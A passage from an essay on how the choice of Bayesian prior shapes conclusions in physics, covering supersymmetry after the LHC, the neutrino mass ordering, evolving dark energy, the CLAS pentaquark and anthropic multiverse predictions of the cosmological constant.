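The 50% share for split supersymmetry affects the result more than any of the measures discussed so far. The model treats failed searches as excluding all other versions, so this share is also the probability of finding nothing if supersymmetry is true. Dawid and Wells offer little argument for it beyond treating the two kinds as equally probable before the evidence.

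The next table shows how each physicist's credence changes over the LHC period if we vary this share. The earlier credences change too, because only the other versions help explain the scale gap.

| Share given to split supersymmetry | Optimist | Neutral | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% → 23% | 74% → 19% | 25% → 5% |
| 25% | 85% → 43% | 72% → 37% | 24% → 11% |
| 50% | 82% → 61% | 69% → 54% | 22% → 19% |
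| 90% | 71% → 73% | 60% → 68% | 19% → 30% |

People who were almost certain before the LHC that supersymmetry would be the ordinary kind should have lost most of their confidence in supersymmetry, while those who always expected the split kind should be slightly more confident in it than before. Dawid and Wells's finding that confidence should fall moderately applies to people roughly midway between these views.

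A logarithmic prior could justify giving low-energy supersymmetry a probability of 50%. In their talk, Dawid and Wells separate it at 10 TeV from versions inspired by split supersymmetry, which extend to 1,000 TeV. If the mass scale can be anything from 0.1 to 1,000 TeV, there are two factors of ten on each side of 10 TeV, so a logarithmic prior gives each side half the probability. A flat prior over the same range would put 99% above 10 TeV. Dawid and Wells say they treat parameter ranges linearly as probabilities, and under that rule the failed searches would barely lower belief in supersymmetry.

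Some versions of supersymmetry other than split supersymmetry also survive. Constantin and colleagues describe versions in which the superpartners of the Higgs bosons weigh no more than about 200 to 400 GeV and the other superpartners can be much heavier. These versions remain natural by one measure of fine-tuning, and the LHC tends to miss Higgs superpartners this light. Counting these versions would make the failed searches weaker evidence against supersymmetry and let it keep some of its credit for explaining the scale gap.

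The model also leaves out a connection between the Higgs mass and the top squark masses, because it counts only whether the Higgs boson is lighter than 150 GeV. Without quantum corrections, the Higgs boson in the simplest supersymmetric theory would be lighter than the Z boson, whose mass is 91 GeV. According to Constantin and colleagues, raising its mass to the measured 125 GeV requires either top squarks with an average mass of about 3 TeV or more, or unusually large mixing between the two kinds of top squark. The measured Higgs mass therefore already suggested that top squarks might be too heavy for the LHC to find.

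Nearly all of the final 54% credence belongs to split versions of supersymmetry, whose lightest particles the upgraded LHC may be unable to detect. The 54% therefore shouldn't be read as a prediction that the upgraded LHC will find superpartners.

### Are the explanations independent?

The model assumes that an unknown explanation of the particle families is independent of an unknown explanation of the converging forces. The neutral physicist gives each a 2.5% probability, so the probability that both exist is only about 0.06%. But unification explains both facts with one idea, and an unknown rival might do the same.

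Suppose the neutral physicist assigns 2.5% to a single unknown idea that explains both. The hypothesis of neither supersymmetry nor unification then fits the evidence much better, and the neutral physicist's credence in supersymmetry falls from 29% to 23% over the LHC period, instead of from 69% to 54%. The optimist's falls from 48% to 30%, instead of from 82% to 61%, and the pessimist's stays at about 8%. This is the extreme case because it assumes the two explanations always come together. It lowers the final credences more than the wider disagreement over force strengths does. For example, raising the chance of accidental convergence from 0.1% to 4.7% lowers the neutral physicist's final credence from 54% to 43%.

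Assuming that supersymmetry and unification are independent, by contrast, may make the final credence in supersymmetry too low. String theory implies supersymmetry, and some physicists may have shared reasons for believing in both supersymmetry and unification. If the neutral physicist gave the combination a prior of 1% instead of 0.5%, the final credence would be about 70%.

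## How far do published results move when only the prior changes?

Real physicists, like the four imaginary ones in Dawid and Wells's model, have applied different priors to the same data and reached different conclusions. Three published disputes of this kind concern neutrino masses, the behaviour of dark energy and a particle that later experiments failed to find.

### The ordering of the neutrino masses

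Nobody has yet measured any of the three neutrino masses, m₁, m₂ and m₃. But neutrinos change type as they travel, and the pattern of these oscillations depends on the differences between the squares of the masses. The squares of m₁ and m₂ differ by about 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ eV², and the square of m₃ differs from both by about 2.5 × 10⁻³ eV². In the normal ordering m₃ is the largest mass, and in the inverted ordering it is the smallest. The masses must therefore add up to at least 0.059 eV in the normal ordering and 0.099 eV in the inverted one.

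Cosmologists can limit the sum of the neutrino masses, because heavier neutrinos would have left matter more smoothly distributed. By 2017 the limit was about 0.13 eV, which allows both orderings. Simpson, Jimenez and colleagues (2017), in *Strong Bayesian Evidence for the Normal Neutrino Hierarchy*, nevertheless calculated odds of 42 to 1 for the normal ordering, starting from even odds.

Their prior treats the three masses as draws from a single distribution that is bell-shaped in the logarithm of the mass. They gave its centre and width logarithmic priors of their own and averaged over both. Statisticians call this a hierarchical prior.

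A logarithmic prior favours the normal ordering because it spreads each neutrino mass across many factors of ten, which makes two nearly equal masses unlikely. If the lightest mass is close to zero, the other two are about 0.009 and 0.050 eV in the normal ordering, but 0.049 and 0.050 eV, within about 2% of each other, in the inverted one. The prior gives a narrow range of m², with width δ, a probability proportional to δ/m². Experiments determine the smaller difference in m² equally well in both orderings, so δ is the same, but the m² it fixes is 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ eV² in the normal ordering and 2.5 × 10⁻³ eV² in the inverted one. This favours the normal ordering by a factor of 33, close to the 32 to 1 that Simpson and colleagues get from a simple logarithmic prior.

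The hierarchical prior weakens this effect at first because it includes narrow distributions in which all three masses are nearly equal, which both orderings allow. With the oscillation data and only a loose laboratory limit on the sum of the masses, the odds are 2.6 to 1 for the normal ordering. Adding the cosmological limit excludes large, nearly equal masses, which removes most of the inverted ordering's probability and raises the odds to 42 to 1.

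Schwetz, Freese and colleagues (2017), in *Comment on "Strong Evidence for the Normal Neutrino Hierarchy"*, replied that the prior had produced almost all of this preference. Earlier analyses had found odds of only 2 or 3 to 1, using priors that made the orderings about equally probable before the cosmological data were included. The fit supports their objection. If the cosmological limit comes from a bell curve centred on zero, as Simpson and colleagues assume, the lightest normal masses fit about twice as well as the lightest inverted ones. The remaining factor of about 20 in the odds comes from averaging over the prior.

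Simpson and colleagues considered their prior neutral because it treats the three masses alike and gives the orderings equal probability before any oscillation data. Gariazzo, Gerbino and colleagues (2022), in *Neutrino mass and mass ordering*, instead tested neutrality by drawing sets of three masses from a prior. They counted a set as normal if the squares of the two heavier masses were further apart than the squares of the two lighter ones. A prior flat in the logarithm of each mass produced 2.7 normal sets for every inverted one, and a very broad bell-shaped prior produced 16.

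The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether the sizes of the two measured differences are evidence about the ordering. The sizes are evidence if the masses came from a distribution spread over many factors of ten. Schwetz and colleagues grant that this idea has some appeal, since the masses of other particles are spread out this way. Without some such assumption, the sizes favour neither ordering, because both orderings are compatible with them.

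### Later odds and the state of the measurement

*Neutrino Masses and Mass Hierarchy* (2022) reported "decisive" evidence for the normal ordering under both the hierarchical prior and a reference prior. Gariazzo and colleagues disputed this after trying five priors on the same data. Without the oscillation experiments' preference for the normal ordering, their Bayes factors ranged from just over 5 to about 175. When they included that preference, the probabilities were equivalent to significances of 2.7 to 3.7 standard deviations (σ).

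They recommended the lowest figure, 2.7σ, and called it moderate evidence. But 2.7σ corresponds to odds of about 140 to 1, and anything above 100 to 1 counts as decisive on the Bayesian scale their opponents used. Particle physicists usually ask for 5σ before they claim a discovery, so part of the dispute was about labels.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies, has since helped lower the limit on the sum of the neutrino masses to 0.064 eV, well below the inverted ordering's minimum. *From Evidence to Evident* (Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the odds with four priors.

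| Prior on the masses | Bayes factor for the normal ordering |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical, logarithmic | 11,000 |
| Independent, logarithmic | 11,000 |
| Hierarchical, linear | 2,300 |
| Reference prior | 510 |

Switching from a linear to a logarithmic prior raises the Bayes factor about tenfold on average, while making the prior hierarchical only doubles it. The Bayes factors from the reference prior and the original hierarchical prior now differ by a factor of 22. Similar priors gave a difference of about 33 in the 2022 comparison, so the choice of prior still matters despite better data. The data's contribution has also grown, as the lightest masses in the normal ordering now fit the cosmological data about 12 times better than the lightest in the inverted ordering, compared with twice as well in 2017.

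All four figures include a factor of 21 for the oscillation experiments. (This may be too low. Physicists measure misfit with a number called χ², and a difference of Δχ² between two best fits means a likelihood ratio of e^(Δχ²/2). Jimenez and colleagues quote a Δχ² of 9.4, which would give a factor of 110.)

The cosmological evidence has a weakness that no prior on the masses can fix. The best-fitting sum of the masses is −0.036 eV, which is impossible, and even the smallest sum the normal ordering allows is 2.2 standard deviations higher. This is either a statistical fluctuation or a sign that something is wrong with the data or the cosmological model. If dark energy changes over time, the best fit becomes positive, and the lightest normal masses fit only twice as well as the lightest inverted ones. Jimenez and colleagues still report a Bayes factor above 40 in that case with the reference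 prior, but the oscillation experiments contribute about half or more of its logarithm.

Oscillation experiments can determine the neutrino mass ordering without a prior on the absolute masses, because oscillations depend only on the differences between the squared masses. JUNO, a detector in China that observes antineutrinos from nuclear reactors about 50 km away, published its first result on the ordering in September 2026. *Measurement of Neutrino Oscillation Parameters at JUNO* (Adam, Ahola and colleagues, 2026) combines JUNO's data with those of other experiments and reports a 2.1σ preference for the normal ordering and a Bayes factor of 10. The likelihood ratio between the two best fits is about 11, so averaging over the parameters made almost no difference.

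The uncertainty about the neutrino mass ordering comes from the measurements. Machado and Pinheiro (2026) show in *Where does the neutrino Mass Ordering preference come from?* that two accelerator experiments, T2K in Japan and NOvA in the United States, shift the combined result in opposite directions. If NOvA had measured T2K's value for the larger mass-squared difference, these data would disfavour the normal ordering at 1.7σ.

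Atmospheric neutrinos provide much stronger evidence for the normal ordering than the odds of 42 to 1 from 2017, and this evidence needs no assumption about how nature distributes masses. *Evidence for Normal Neutrino Ordering with Combined Atmospheric Neutrino Experiments* (Jin, Argüelles and colleagues, 2026) excludes the inverted ordering at 3.3σ, or 3.9σ with JUNO's data added. With JUNO included, the data are about 1,900 times likelier under the best normal fit than under the best inverted one. Simpson and colleagues may well have been right about the ordering, but that would not vindicate their prior, because many other priors favoured the same answer.

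### Does dark energy change over time?

Dark energy is whatever makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. Cosmologists describe it by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. For a cosmological constant, w is always −1. To test for change, they usually let w depend on the scale factor a, which equals 1 today:

$$w(a)=w_0+w_a(1-a)$$

A cosmological constant has w₀ = −1 and w_a = 0. The w₀–w_a formula is a convenient description of dark energy rather than a theory of it, so neither parameter has a natural range.

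DESI's 2025 data fit best if dark energy changes over time. *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded* (2026) compares the collaboration's significances with Bayes factors for the same data. DESI data alone favour changing dark energy at 1.7σ, but the Bayes factor favours a cosmological constant by 4.3 to 1. Adding cosmic microwave background data raises the significance to 3.1σ, but the Bayes factor still favours a constant by 1.8 to 1.

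This is the Jeffreys–Lindley effect with two parameters. The 3.1σ comes from a Δχ² of 12.5, so the data are e^6.25, or about 520, times more probable under the best-fitting model of changing dark energy than under constant dark energy. Averaging over the prior reduces that ratio by a factor of about 900.

A simplified calculation shows how much the width matters. Suppose the likelihood and the prior are both bell-shaped, the prior is centred on a cosmological constant, and it is r times as wide as the measurement uncertainty in every direction. The Bayes factor for changing dark energy is then

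$$B=\frac{1}{1+r^2}\exp\left(\frac{\Delta\chi^2}{2}\,\frac{r^2}{1+r^2}\right)$$

With a Δχ² of 12.5, this gives the following results.

| Width of the prior, relative to the uncertainty | Bayes factor for changing dark energy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 11 |
| 2.3 | 30 |
| 10 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.05 |

A very narrow prior makes the two hypotheses nearly identical, so the Bayes factor is close to 1. It rises as the prior widens to include the values that fit, then falls once most of the added values fit badly. The published Bayes factor of 0.57 corresponds to a width of about 30. Depending on the prior's width, the same data could support odds of 30 to 1 for changing dark energy or 20 to 1 against it. No prior of this kind gives more than about 30 to 1 in favor, so 3.1σ is weaker evidence than it may sound.

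The rising part of the table also has a counterpart in a published analysis. *Dynamical Dark Energy in light of the DESI DR2 Baryonic Acoustic Oscillations* (2025) lets w vary more freely over time, within limits set by an adjustable prior. At the prior's tightest setting, the model reduces to a cosmological constant. The evidence that w changes grew as the prior loosened, so a looser prior does not always penalize the more complicated model.

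The choice of supernova data can change the Bayes factor about as much as the choice of prior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy* (2025) reports that adding supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey to DESI and microwave background data moved the Bayes factor to 28 to 1 in favor of changing dark energy. That is a shift by a factor of about 50, the same as making a wide prior seven times narrower in both parameters. Those supernovae conflict with the other data if dark energy is constant, and letting it change removes much of the conflict. But cosmologists later recalibrated the supernovae, and *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded* attributes the preference to the old calibration.

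Changing dark energy fits the DESI and microwave background data better than a constant does, by a Δχ² of 12.5, whatever the prior. Whether that improvement justifies two more parameters depends on the prior. New data could settle the question if the effect is real. If the uncertainties halved and the best fit stayed where it is, Δχ² would rise to 50, and even someone whose prior is now 30 times as wide as the uncertainty would get odds of about 20 million to 1 for changing dark energy. If the uncertainties halved but the best fit moved towards a constant, so that Δχ² stayed at 12.5, the same person would favour a constant by about 7 to 1.

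### The CLAS pentaquark

Most particles made of quarks contain two or three of them, counting antiquarks. In the early 2000s several experiments reported signs of a pentaquark, which contains five. One of them, CLAS at Jefferson Lab in the United States, found a peak with a significance of 5.2σ. A repeat with about seven times as much data showed no significant peak.

*A Bayesian analysis of pentaquark signals from CLAS data* (Ireland, McKinnon and colleagues, 2007) reanalysed both searches. It compared a smooth background with four parameters to the same background plus a peak, which adds three parameters for position, width and height. It concluded that the first data set was inconclusive and, if anything, weak evidence against a peak.

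*Bayesian Analysis of Pentaquark Signals from CLAS Data* used a flat prior for each parameter, extending 50% either side of the best-fitting value, and said that this represented "the least initial bias". Cousins (2008), in a comment on the paper, objected that the choice of variables and the 50% were both arbitrary. The priors on the background parameters largely cancel in the Bayes factor, but the three for the peak do not. Widening the ranges from 25% to 75% either side makes each of these three priors a third as high near the best fit, which lowers the Bayes factor for a pentaquark by a factor of 27. Centring the priors on the best fit also uses the data twice.

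In a published reply, two members of the collaboration said that other priors had made no significant difference. Cousins answered that they had not listed the priors they tried or given any numerical results, and that their claim was hard to reconcile with his factor of 27.

With the larger data set, the argument about priors no longer mattered for the pentaquark itself. *Have Pentaquark States Been seen?* reports that the original analysis had also underestimated the background, which made the peak look more significant than it was. That mistake was in the model of the data, so a better prior for the peak would not have corrected it.

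### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis repeats a calculation with different priors to see how much the result changes. Cousins endorses the statistician Michael Goldstein's advice to cover the range of priors that scientists in the field could reasonably hold and report the resulting range of conclusions. For a Bayes factor, an analyst should separately vary the limits of each prior that does not cancel between the hypotheses, then try other shapes and other variables.

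Reporting the fit separately from the penalty for a wide prior lets readers who prefer another prior see which part of the result to adjust. *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025) does this by giving the average fit over the parameter values that remain plausible after the data, alongside the Bayes factor. Analysts can also test a prior before using any data, as Gariazzo and colleagues did when they counted how often each prior produced a normal ordering.

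How far a result moves depends on which alternative priors the analyst tries. Simpson and colleagues ran a sensitivity analysis in 2017. For a limit of 0.15 eV, a prior that favoured narrower distributions lowered their odds from 31:1 to 17:1, and replacing the bell curve with a flat-topped one had little effect. But every prior they tried was logarithmic, and Jimenez and colleagues later found that the choice between logarithmic and linear priors mattered most. Their comparison is better designed because it varies that choice and the hierarchical structure independently.

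Results can also agree across priors even when all the calculations share a fault. For example, every calculation in the 2026 neutrino comparison uses the same cosmological limit, so they all share the problem of its impossible best-fitting sum. To find such faults, an analyst has to change the data or the model, as Machado and Pinheiro did when they moved one experiment's result to match another's.

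When priors give different results, a sensitivity analysis cannot show which one to believe. Jimenez and colleagues propose using the data to choose. They treat the hierarchical prior and the reference prior as rival hypotheses, and find that the data favour the hierarchical one by 4,700 to 1. The reference prior predicted the data badly because it put most of its probability on masses much larger than cosmology allows. This is a fair reason to prefer the hierarchical prior of the two, but not to think it correct, since another prior might have predicted the data better still. The odds also depend on the upper limit the analyst sets on the masses. When Jimenez and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 1 eV, the odds rose to about 140,000 to 1, although both limits are far above any mass that fits the data.

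## Could a multiverse supply the missing distribution?

None of the priors in these disputes came from a process known to have set the neutrino masses or the behaviour of dark energy. If many universes exist with different constants, such a process may exist too. It would produce some values more often than others, and physicists could use those frequencies instead of choosing a prior.

*A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen, 2026) describes how this might work. In string theory, an unconfirmed theory that unites gravity with quantum mechanics, the quantities we call constants can change by tunnelling, in which a system crosses a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. A bubble of space with new constants forms inside the old space and expands, and more bubbles can form inside it. Each kind of bubble has a certain chance of forming in a given time, which physicists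 could calculate with a good enough theory.

### Weinberg's prediction of the cosmological constant

In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg asked how large the cosmological constant could be without preventing galaxies from forming. Matter thins out as space expands, but the energy density of empty space stays the same. Once this vacuum energy dominates, the expansion accelerates and gravity can no longer gather matter into new galaxies. The vacuum energy density therefore can't be much larger than the density of matter when the first galaxies formed. *The Cosmological Constant Problems* (Weinberg 2000) puts the limit at about 200 times today's matter density. The observed vacuum energy density is only about 2.3 times today's matter density.

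To turn the limit into a prediction, Weinberg weights each value ρ of the vacuum energy by the number of observers who would find it:

$$p(\rho\,|\,\text{observed})=\frac{N(\rho)\,p(\rho)}{\int N(\rho')\,p(\rho')\,d\rho'}$$

The prior p(ρ) is now the frequency of universes with a given value of ρ. N(ρ) is the average number of observers in such a universe. Weinberg takes this number to be proportional to the share of matter that ends up in galaxies.

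The prior p(ρ) then has almost no effect. Physicists expect it to vary on a scale set by some energy between the electroweak and Planck scales. The range of ρ that allows galaxies is only about 10⁻¹²¹ of the Planck density, and about 10⁻⁵³ of the density set by the electroweak scale. A smooth prior is nearly constant over so narrow a range, so it cancels, as it does when we estimate a parameter from precise data.

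This step fails if zero is a special value, because the prior might then rise sharply or vanish there. Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg, in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, argue that known physics gives zero vacuum energy no special significance. They compare it to zero degrees Fahrenheit in Antarctic ice. The distribution of ice temperatures must vanish at absolute zero and at the melting point, but we wouldn't expect it to do anything unusual at zero degrees Fahrenheit.

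This is a better reason for a flat prior than ignorance, and it largely avoids the problem of choosing a variable. Any variable that changes smoothly and steadily with ρ near zero rescales the tiny range evenly, so a prior that is flat in one such variable is flat in all of them. The exceptions are variables for which zero is a special point, such as the fourth root of ρ.

Martel and colleagues then calculated the share of matter in galaxies. In their simplified model, a region of the early universe collapses only if its density exceeded the average by at least a fraction

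$$\delta=\left(\frac{729\,\rho}{500\,\bar{\rho}}\right)^{1/3}$$

where ρ̄ is the average density of matter at that time. Multiplying the vacuum energy by eight therefore doubles the excess that a region needs. Satellite data on the cosmic microwave background indicated how common each excess was. According to Weinberg, the probability of a vacuum energy no larger than the observed one comes out at 5% to 12%, which he considers a little low but not implausible.

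The calculated probabilities are the same whether the other universes exist or are merely possible, as Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024) note in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*. But the existence of those universes would explain why there are any observers at all. With a single universe and a flat prior up to the Planck density, the probability of galaxies is only about 10⁻¹²¹, but with enough universes, some would almost certainly contain galaxies. Weinberg compares this to the Earth being at a distance from the Sun that allows liquid water, which would be amazing if the Earth were the only planet but is unremarkable given the vast number that exist.

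### When the prior is not flat

Garriga and Vilenkin, in *On likely values of the cosmological constant*, tested the flatness argument on a specific process. They suppose that the vacuum energy is the energy V(φ) of a field φ. Quantum fluctuations during inflation push the field about at random, so different regions end up with every value of φ equally often. This gives a flat distribution for φ, and by the usual rule for changing variables the distribution for the energy is

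$$p(\rho)\propto\frac{1}{|V'(\phi)|}$$

where V′ is the slope of V. To pass for a constant, the energy must hardly change over the age of the universe, so the slope must be extremely small. Even the narrow range of energies that allows galaxies then corresponds to a huge range of φ, and Garriga and Vilenkin see no reason for the slope to stay the same across it.

One of their examples is a sloping line with ripples. If the ripples make the slope vary between half and one and a half times its average, the prior density varies by a factor of three. (The effect on Weinberg's probability would be small if the range contained many ripples, because they would average out.)

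A larger effect comes from a field whose lowest energy is exactly zero, with V proportional to φⁿ. The prior density is then proportional to ρ^(−(n−1)/n), which increases as ρ approaches zero for n above 1. With Garriga and Vilenkin's approximate formula for galaxy formation, the probability of a vacuum energy no larger than ours is 6% for n = 1 (a flat prior), 33% for n = 2 and 64% for n = 4. The higher values of n fit our vacuum energy better, but these models assume that something unknown has set every other contribution to it to zero.

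Weinberg replied that the prior stays flat for a large class of fields. If φ is always multiplied by a very small number in the formula for the energy, the energy curve is stretched out, and its slope barely changes within the range that allows galaxies. He and his critics therefore disagree about which energy curves are plausible, which a deeper theory could settle. *Solutions to the cosmological constant problems* calls the explanation incomplete until such a theory provides the prior.

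The method probably doesn't extend to most other constants. Weinberg points out that a field that set the masses or charges of particles would have to interact with those particles, so particle collisions should already have revealed it. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) still uses a flat prior for the cosmological constant, but finds that the priors for most other cosmological parameters depend heavily on the theory assumed.

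### Counting stars instead of galaxies

Later calculations have estimated the number of observers from stars rather than galaxies. The observed cosmological constant has little effect on star formation. In the simulations of *The impact of dark energy on galaxy formation* (2017), it reduces the total mass of stars ever formed by about 15%.

Sorini and colleagues calculated how much ordinary matter eventually turns into stars for values of the cosmological constant up to 100,000 times the observed one. The share is 23% in our universe and peaks at about 27% when the constant is a tenth as large. It drops below 5% only when the constant is more than 100 times the observed value. A flat prior gives far more weight to the wide range of values above ours than to the narrow range below. The median observer would therefore find a constant 539 times the observed one, and only 0.5% of observers would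 find one as small as ours.

Martel and colleagues had written that their explanation would fail if the observed value were less than a hundredth of the average. By that standard, the new result counts against it. But in 2022, simulations by Oh and colleagues gave a median only 8 times the observed value and a probability of 13%. In the model used by Sorini and colleagues, universes with a large constant form most of their stars in the distant future, which probably accounts for much of the difference. That model doesn't explicitly include jets from black holes, which could suppress late star formation and raise the 0.5% probability.

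Sorini and colleagues also tried a prior that is flat in the energy scale of the vacuum, the fourth root of its density. This raises the probability from 0.5% to 39%. They didn't adopt it because they knew of no compelling reason for it apart from the better fit. Garriga and Vilenkin's field with n = 4 would produce this prior, so a physical reason is possible, but nobody has evidence for such a field.

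These probabilities also depend on the assumption that the constant is positive. A prior that is flat through zero gives negative values equal weight, and *Star Formation in the Multiverse* (2008) finds more star formation with a negative constant than with a positive one of the same size.

### Why eternal inflation does not give frequencies

*Does a Fine-Tuned Universe Tell Us Anything About God?* (2025) likens a universe suitable for life to a royal flush, which someone will get if enough people are playing poker. We can calculate the odds of a royal flush, 1 in 649,740, because a deck has a finite number of hands. In most models of inflation, however, inflation is eternal. It ends in some places, but the space still inflating grows fast enough to keep producing new universes forever. Every kind of universe that can form does so infinitely often, so the ratio of one kind to another depends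 on how we count them.

Suppose universes form in pairs, with 1 pair in the first year, 10 in the second, 100 in the third and so on. Observers appear immediately in the fast member of each pair and a year later in the slow member. If we count pair by pair, half of the universes with observers are slow. If we instead count every universe that has observers by the end of the third year, we get 111 fast ones and 11 slow ones. By the end of the sixth year, we get 111,111 and 11,111. The ratio stays close to 10 to 1 however long we wait, because the newest and largest batch of slow universes doesn't have observers yet. The two methods give different fractions even though both eventually include every universe.

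A cut-off is a rule for stopping the count. The proper-time cut-off counts everything up to a given time, as measured by clocks that move with the expanding space, and then lets that time increase. At the rate of inflation that Garriga and Vilenkin assume, the volume that can produce new universes grows by a factor of roughly 10^(10³⁶) every second. Universes one second younger than ours then outnumber those of our age by about the same factor. A typical observer should therefore live in the youngest universe that could contain observers, not in one that is 13.8 billion years old. Physicists call this the youngness paradox and have rejected the proper-time cut-off because of it.

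The scale-factor cut-off stops the count once space has stretched by a given factor, however long that takes. Rapid inflation then brings no such advantage, so the paradox disappears.

A cut-off can fail in the opposite direction by letting Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers. Boltzmann brains are observers that form by chance from thermal or quantum fluctuations, complete with false memories. They are extremely rare, but a universe that lasts forever has unlimited time to produce them after its last star has died. If we count all observers up to some late time, nearly all of them may be Boltzmann brains.

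Page (2014), in *Cosmological Ontology and Epistemology*, turns this into a Bayesian argument. Almost all Boltzmann brains would have disordered experiences, so a theory in which they dominate gives orderly observations like ours a tiny probability. A theory without this problem gains a huge advantage, unless it is so complicated that its prior is equally tiny. Page suggests using the density of observers in space instead of their total number, and giving each moment t a weight of 1/(1+t²), with t in Planck units. The entire future then has about as much weight as the second half of the past. This avoids the divergence at late times, but Page chose the weighting for that purpose rather than deriving it from a known physical process.

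Physicists have proposed dozens of cut-offs, and passing these tests doesn't show that a cut-off is right. The choice of cut-off can also determine whether Weinberg's prediction succeeds. Martel and colleagues said in a footnote that they had not thought through the problem of infinite universes, and suggested counting observers per fixed amount of ordinary matter. In 2018 Barnes and colleagues compared counting by mass with counting inside two regions, the causal patch and the causal diamond. The causal patch is the region from which signals could ever reach one observer. The causal diamond is the part of that patch that signals from the observer's past could also reach. A larger cosmological constant shrinks both regions, so both rules favour small values.

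| Calculation | Prior or rule for counting | Probability of a constant no larger than ours |
|---|---|---|
| Martel and colleagues | Flat prior, share of matter in galaxies | 5–12% |
| Oh and colleagues | Flat prior, share of matter in stars | 13% |
| Sorini and colleagues | Flat prior, share of matter in stars | 0.5% |
| Sorini and colleagues | Flat in the energy scale, share of matter in stars | 39% |
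| Barnes and colleagues | Flat prior, count by mass | 1.9% |
| Barnes and colleagues | Flat prior, causal diamond | 73% |
| Barnes and colleagues | Flat prior, causal patch | 86% |

The last three rows come from the same simulations, the same prior and the same assumption that observers appear 5 billion years after their stars.

Even the flat prior can depend on the cut-off. Garriga and Vilenkin consider separate universes that each have a permanent cosmological constant and grow at a rate that depends on it. If two kinds start with equal volumes, and one triples each time the other doubles, the first has 4 × 10¹⁷ times the volume of the second after 100 steps. As the cut-off moves later, the probability of the fastest-growing kind approaches 1, and nothing suggests that its constant would allow galaxies.

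The problem is less severe for some questions. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) notes that most approaches reach similar conclusions, and that models in which every region ends up with the same physics are easier to handle than those with several disconnected kinds. But a multiverse can explain the constants only if they differ between regions.

### Are we typical observers?

Weinberg's prediction also assumes we are typical, meaning we should reason as if we had been picked at random from all observers. He takes the idea from Vilenkin, who calls it the principle of mediocrity.

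Getting a distribution from a multiverse requires us to decide who counts as an observer. Martel and colleagues calculated how large the vacuum energy would have to be for us to be at the median. With a realistic expansion rate, it would be 12 times the density of matter if a small cluster of stars can produce observers, 6 times if it takes a galaxy like the Milky Way, and 4 times if it takes a group of galaxies. The observed ratio of 2.3 therefore looks more typical if observers require larger structures.

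Benétreau-Dupin (2015), in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Cosmology*, objects that we don't know whether we are typical, and that the uniform distributions used in such arguments don't adequately represent ignorance. The principle of indifference thus raises the same difficulty for observers as it does for parameter values. Even if a process creates universes at random, no known process then picks one of their inhabitants to be us.

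Page argues against simply dropping the assumption. If a theory implies that every possible observation occurs somewhere, it gives a probability of 1 to someone seeing what we see, whatever we see. To prevent such a theory from being favored automatically, Page requires the probabilities a theory assigns to the observations it predicts to add up to 1. This rule makes some weighting of the observations necessary, but it doesn't determine which weighting is right.

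### What string theory has supplied

String theorists call the theory's many possible sets of constants the landscape. Weinberg's explanation requires a very large landscape. If values of the cosmological constant are spread evenly up to the Planck density, there must be at least about 10¹²¹ of them before one is likely to fall within the range that allows galaxies. Janssen reports that the number of values appears to be gigantic, and tunnelling offers a way to produce them all. He also cautions that the multiverse is not a rigorous consequence of string theory, which physicists only partly understand.

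The landscape has not supplied the frequencies. Hall and Nomura (2007) explain in *Evidence for the Multiverse in the Standard Model and Beyond* that the distribution we should expect to observe depends on how many solutions of the theory have each value, how often the multiverse produces bubbles with each solution, and how many observers result. If 90% of the solutions have heavy superpartners, but each solution with light ones produces bubbles 100 times as often, only about 8% of the bubbles would have heavy superpartners.

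Even the number of solutions of each kind is hard to establish. When Hall and Nomura wrote, it was an open question whether the landscape favours light or heavy superpartners, so the landscape couldn't replace the flat and logarithmic priors used for supersymmetry. Sorini and colleagues add that negative cosmological constants arise naturally in the landscape, but a small positive one is still hard to obtain.

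### What a selecting process would settle

If we knew the dynamics that selected the parameters' values, we would not need to choose a prior by indifference. If Garriga and Vilenkin's field existed, someone who preferred a prior flat in a different variable would be mistaken about the field, just as they would be mistaken about the table in Bayes's example of a level table.

Knowing how often each kind of bubble universe forms would not tell us how to compare infinite numbers of them or how to weight the observers inside. We would still face the measure problem, but over universes instead of parameter values. Astronomers can't settle it by counting other universes. Martel and colleagues accept that an observed value can count against their explanation, and that observation alone can't confirm that other universes exist.

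The infinities would not arise if inflation lasted a finite time and produced a finite volume. But Garriga and Vilenkin expect that even if the original inflation ended everywhere, the present accelerated expansion would continue and occasionally create new inflating regions, so the total volume would still grow without limit.

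## Can one reason with many priors at once, or with no numbers?

Without a known process that selects the constants, a Bayesian has to pick a prior with no way to check it. Some philosophers think it is a mistake to pick just one, and would instead use many priors at once and rely on the conclusions those priors share. Others doubt that probabilities of any kind can describe a state in which we have no evidence.

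### Absence of support and improbability

Norton (2010), in *Cosmic Confusions*, starts from the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. If a probability near 1 means strong support for a claim, then a probability near 0 means strong support for its negation. The scale therefore runs from belief to disbelief and has no value for a claim we have no evidence about. Assigning 1/2 to every such claim doesn't work, because three mutually exclusive claims can't all have a probability of 1/2.

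Norton's main example compares two kinds of multiverse. Suppose a random process creates universes and is known to spread some constant K over a very wide range. We then have good evidence that K doesn't lie between 0 and 1 in a given universe. Suppose instead that other universes exist but we know nothing about how they got their constants. A Bayesian with a wide prior again concludes that K probably lies outside this interval. Norton objects that in this case we have no evidence that K lies inside the interval or outside it.

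He proposes giving the same value, I, to every claim that the evidence leaves completely open. I isn't a probability, and it doesn't grow when we join several open claims with "or". One of his arguments for it uses negation. If we know nothing about K except that it is positive, we have as much support for K < 1 as for K > 1, and as much for K < 2 as for K > 2. A range also can't have less support than a part of it. Writing S for support,

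$$S(K<1)\le S(K<2)=S(K>2)\le S(K>1)=S(K<1)$$

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all four must be equal.

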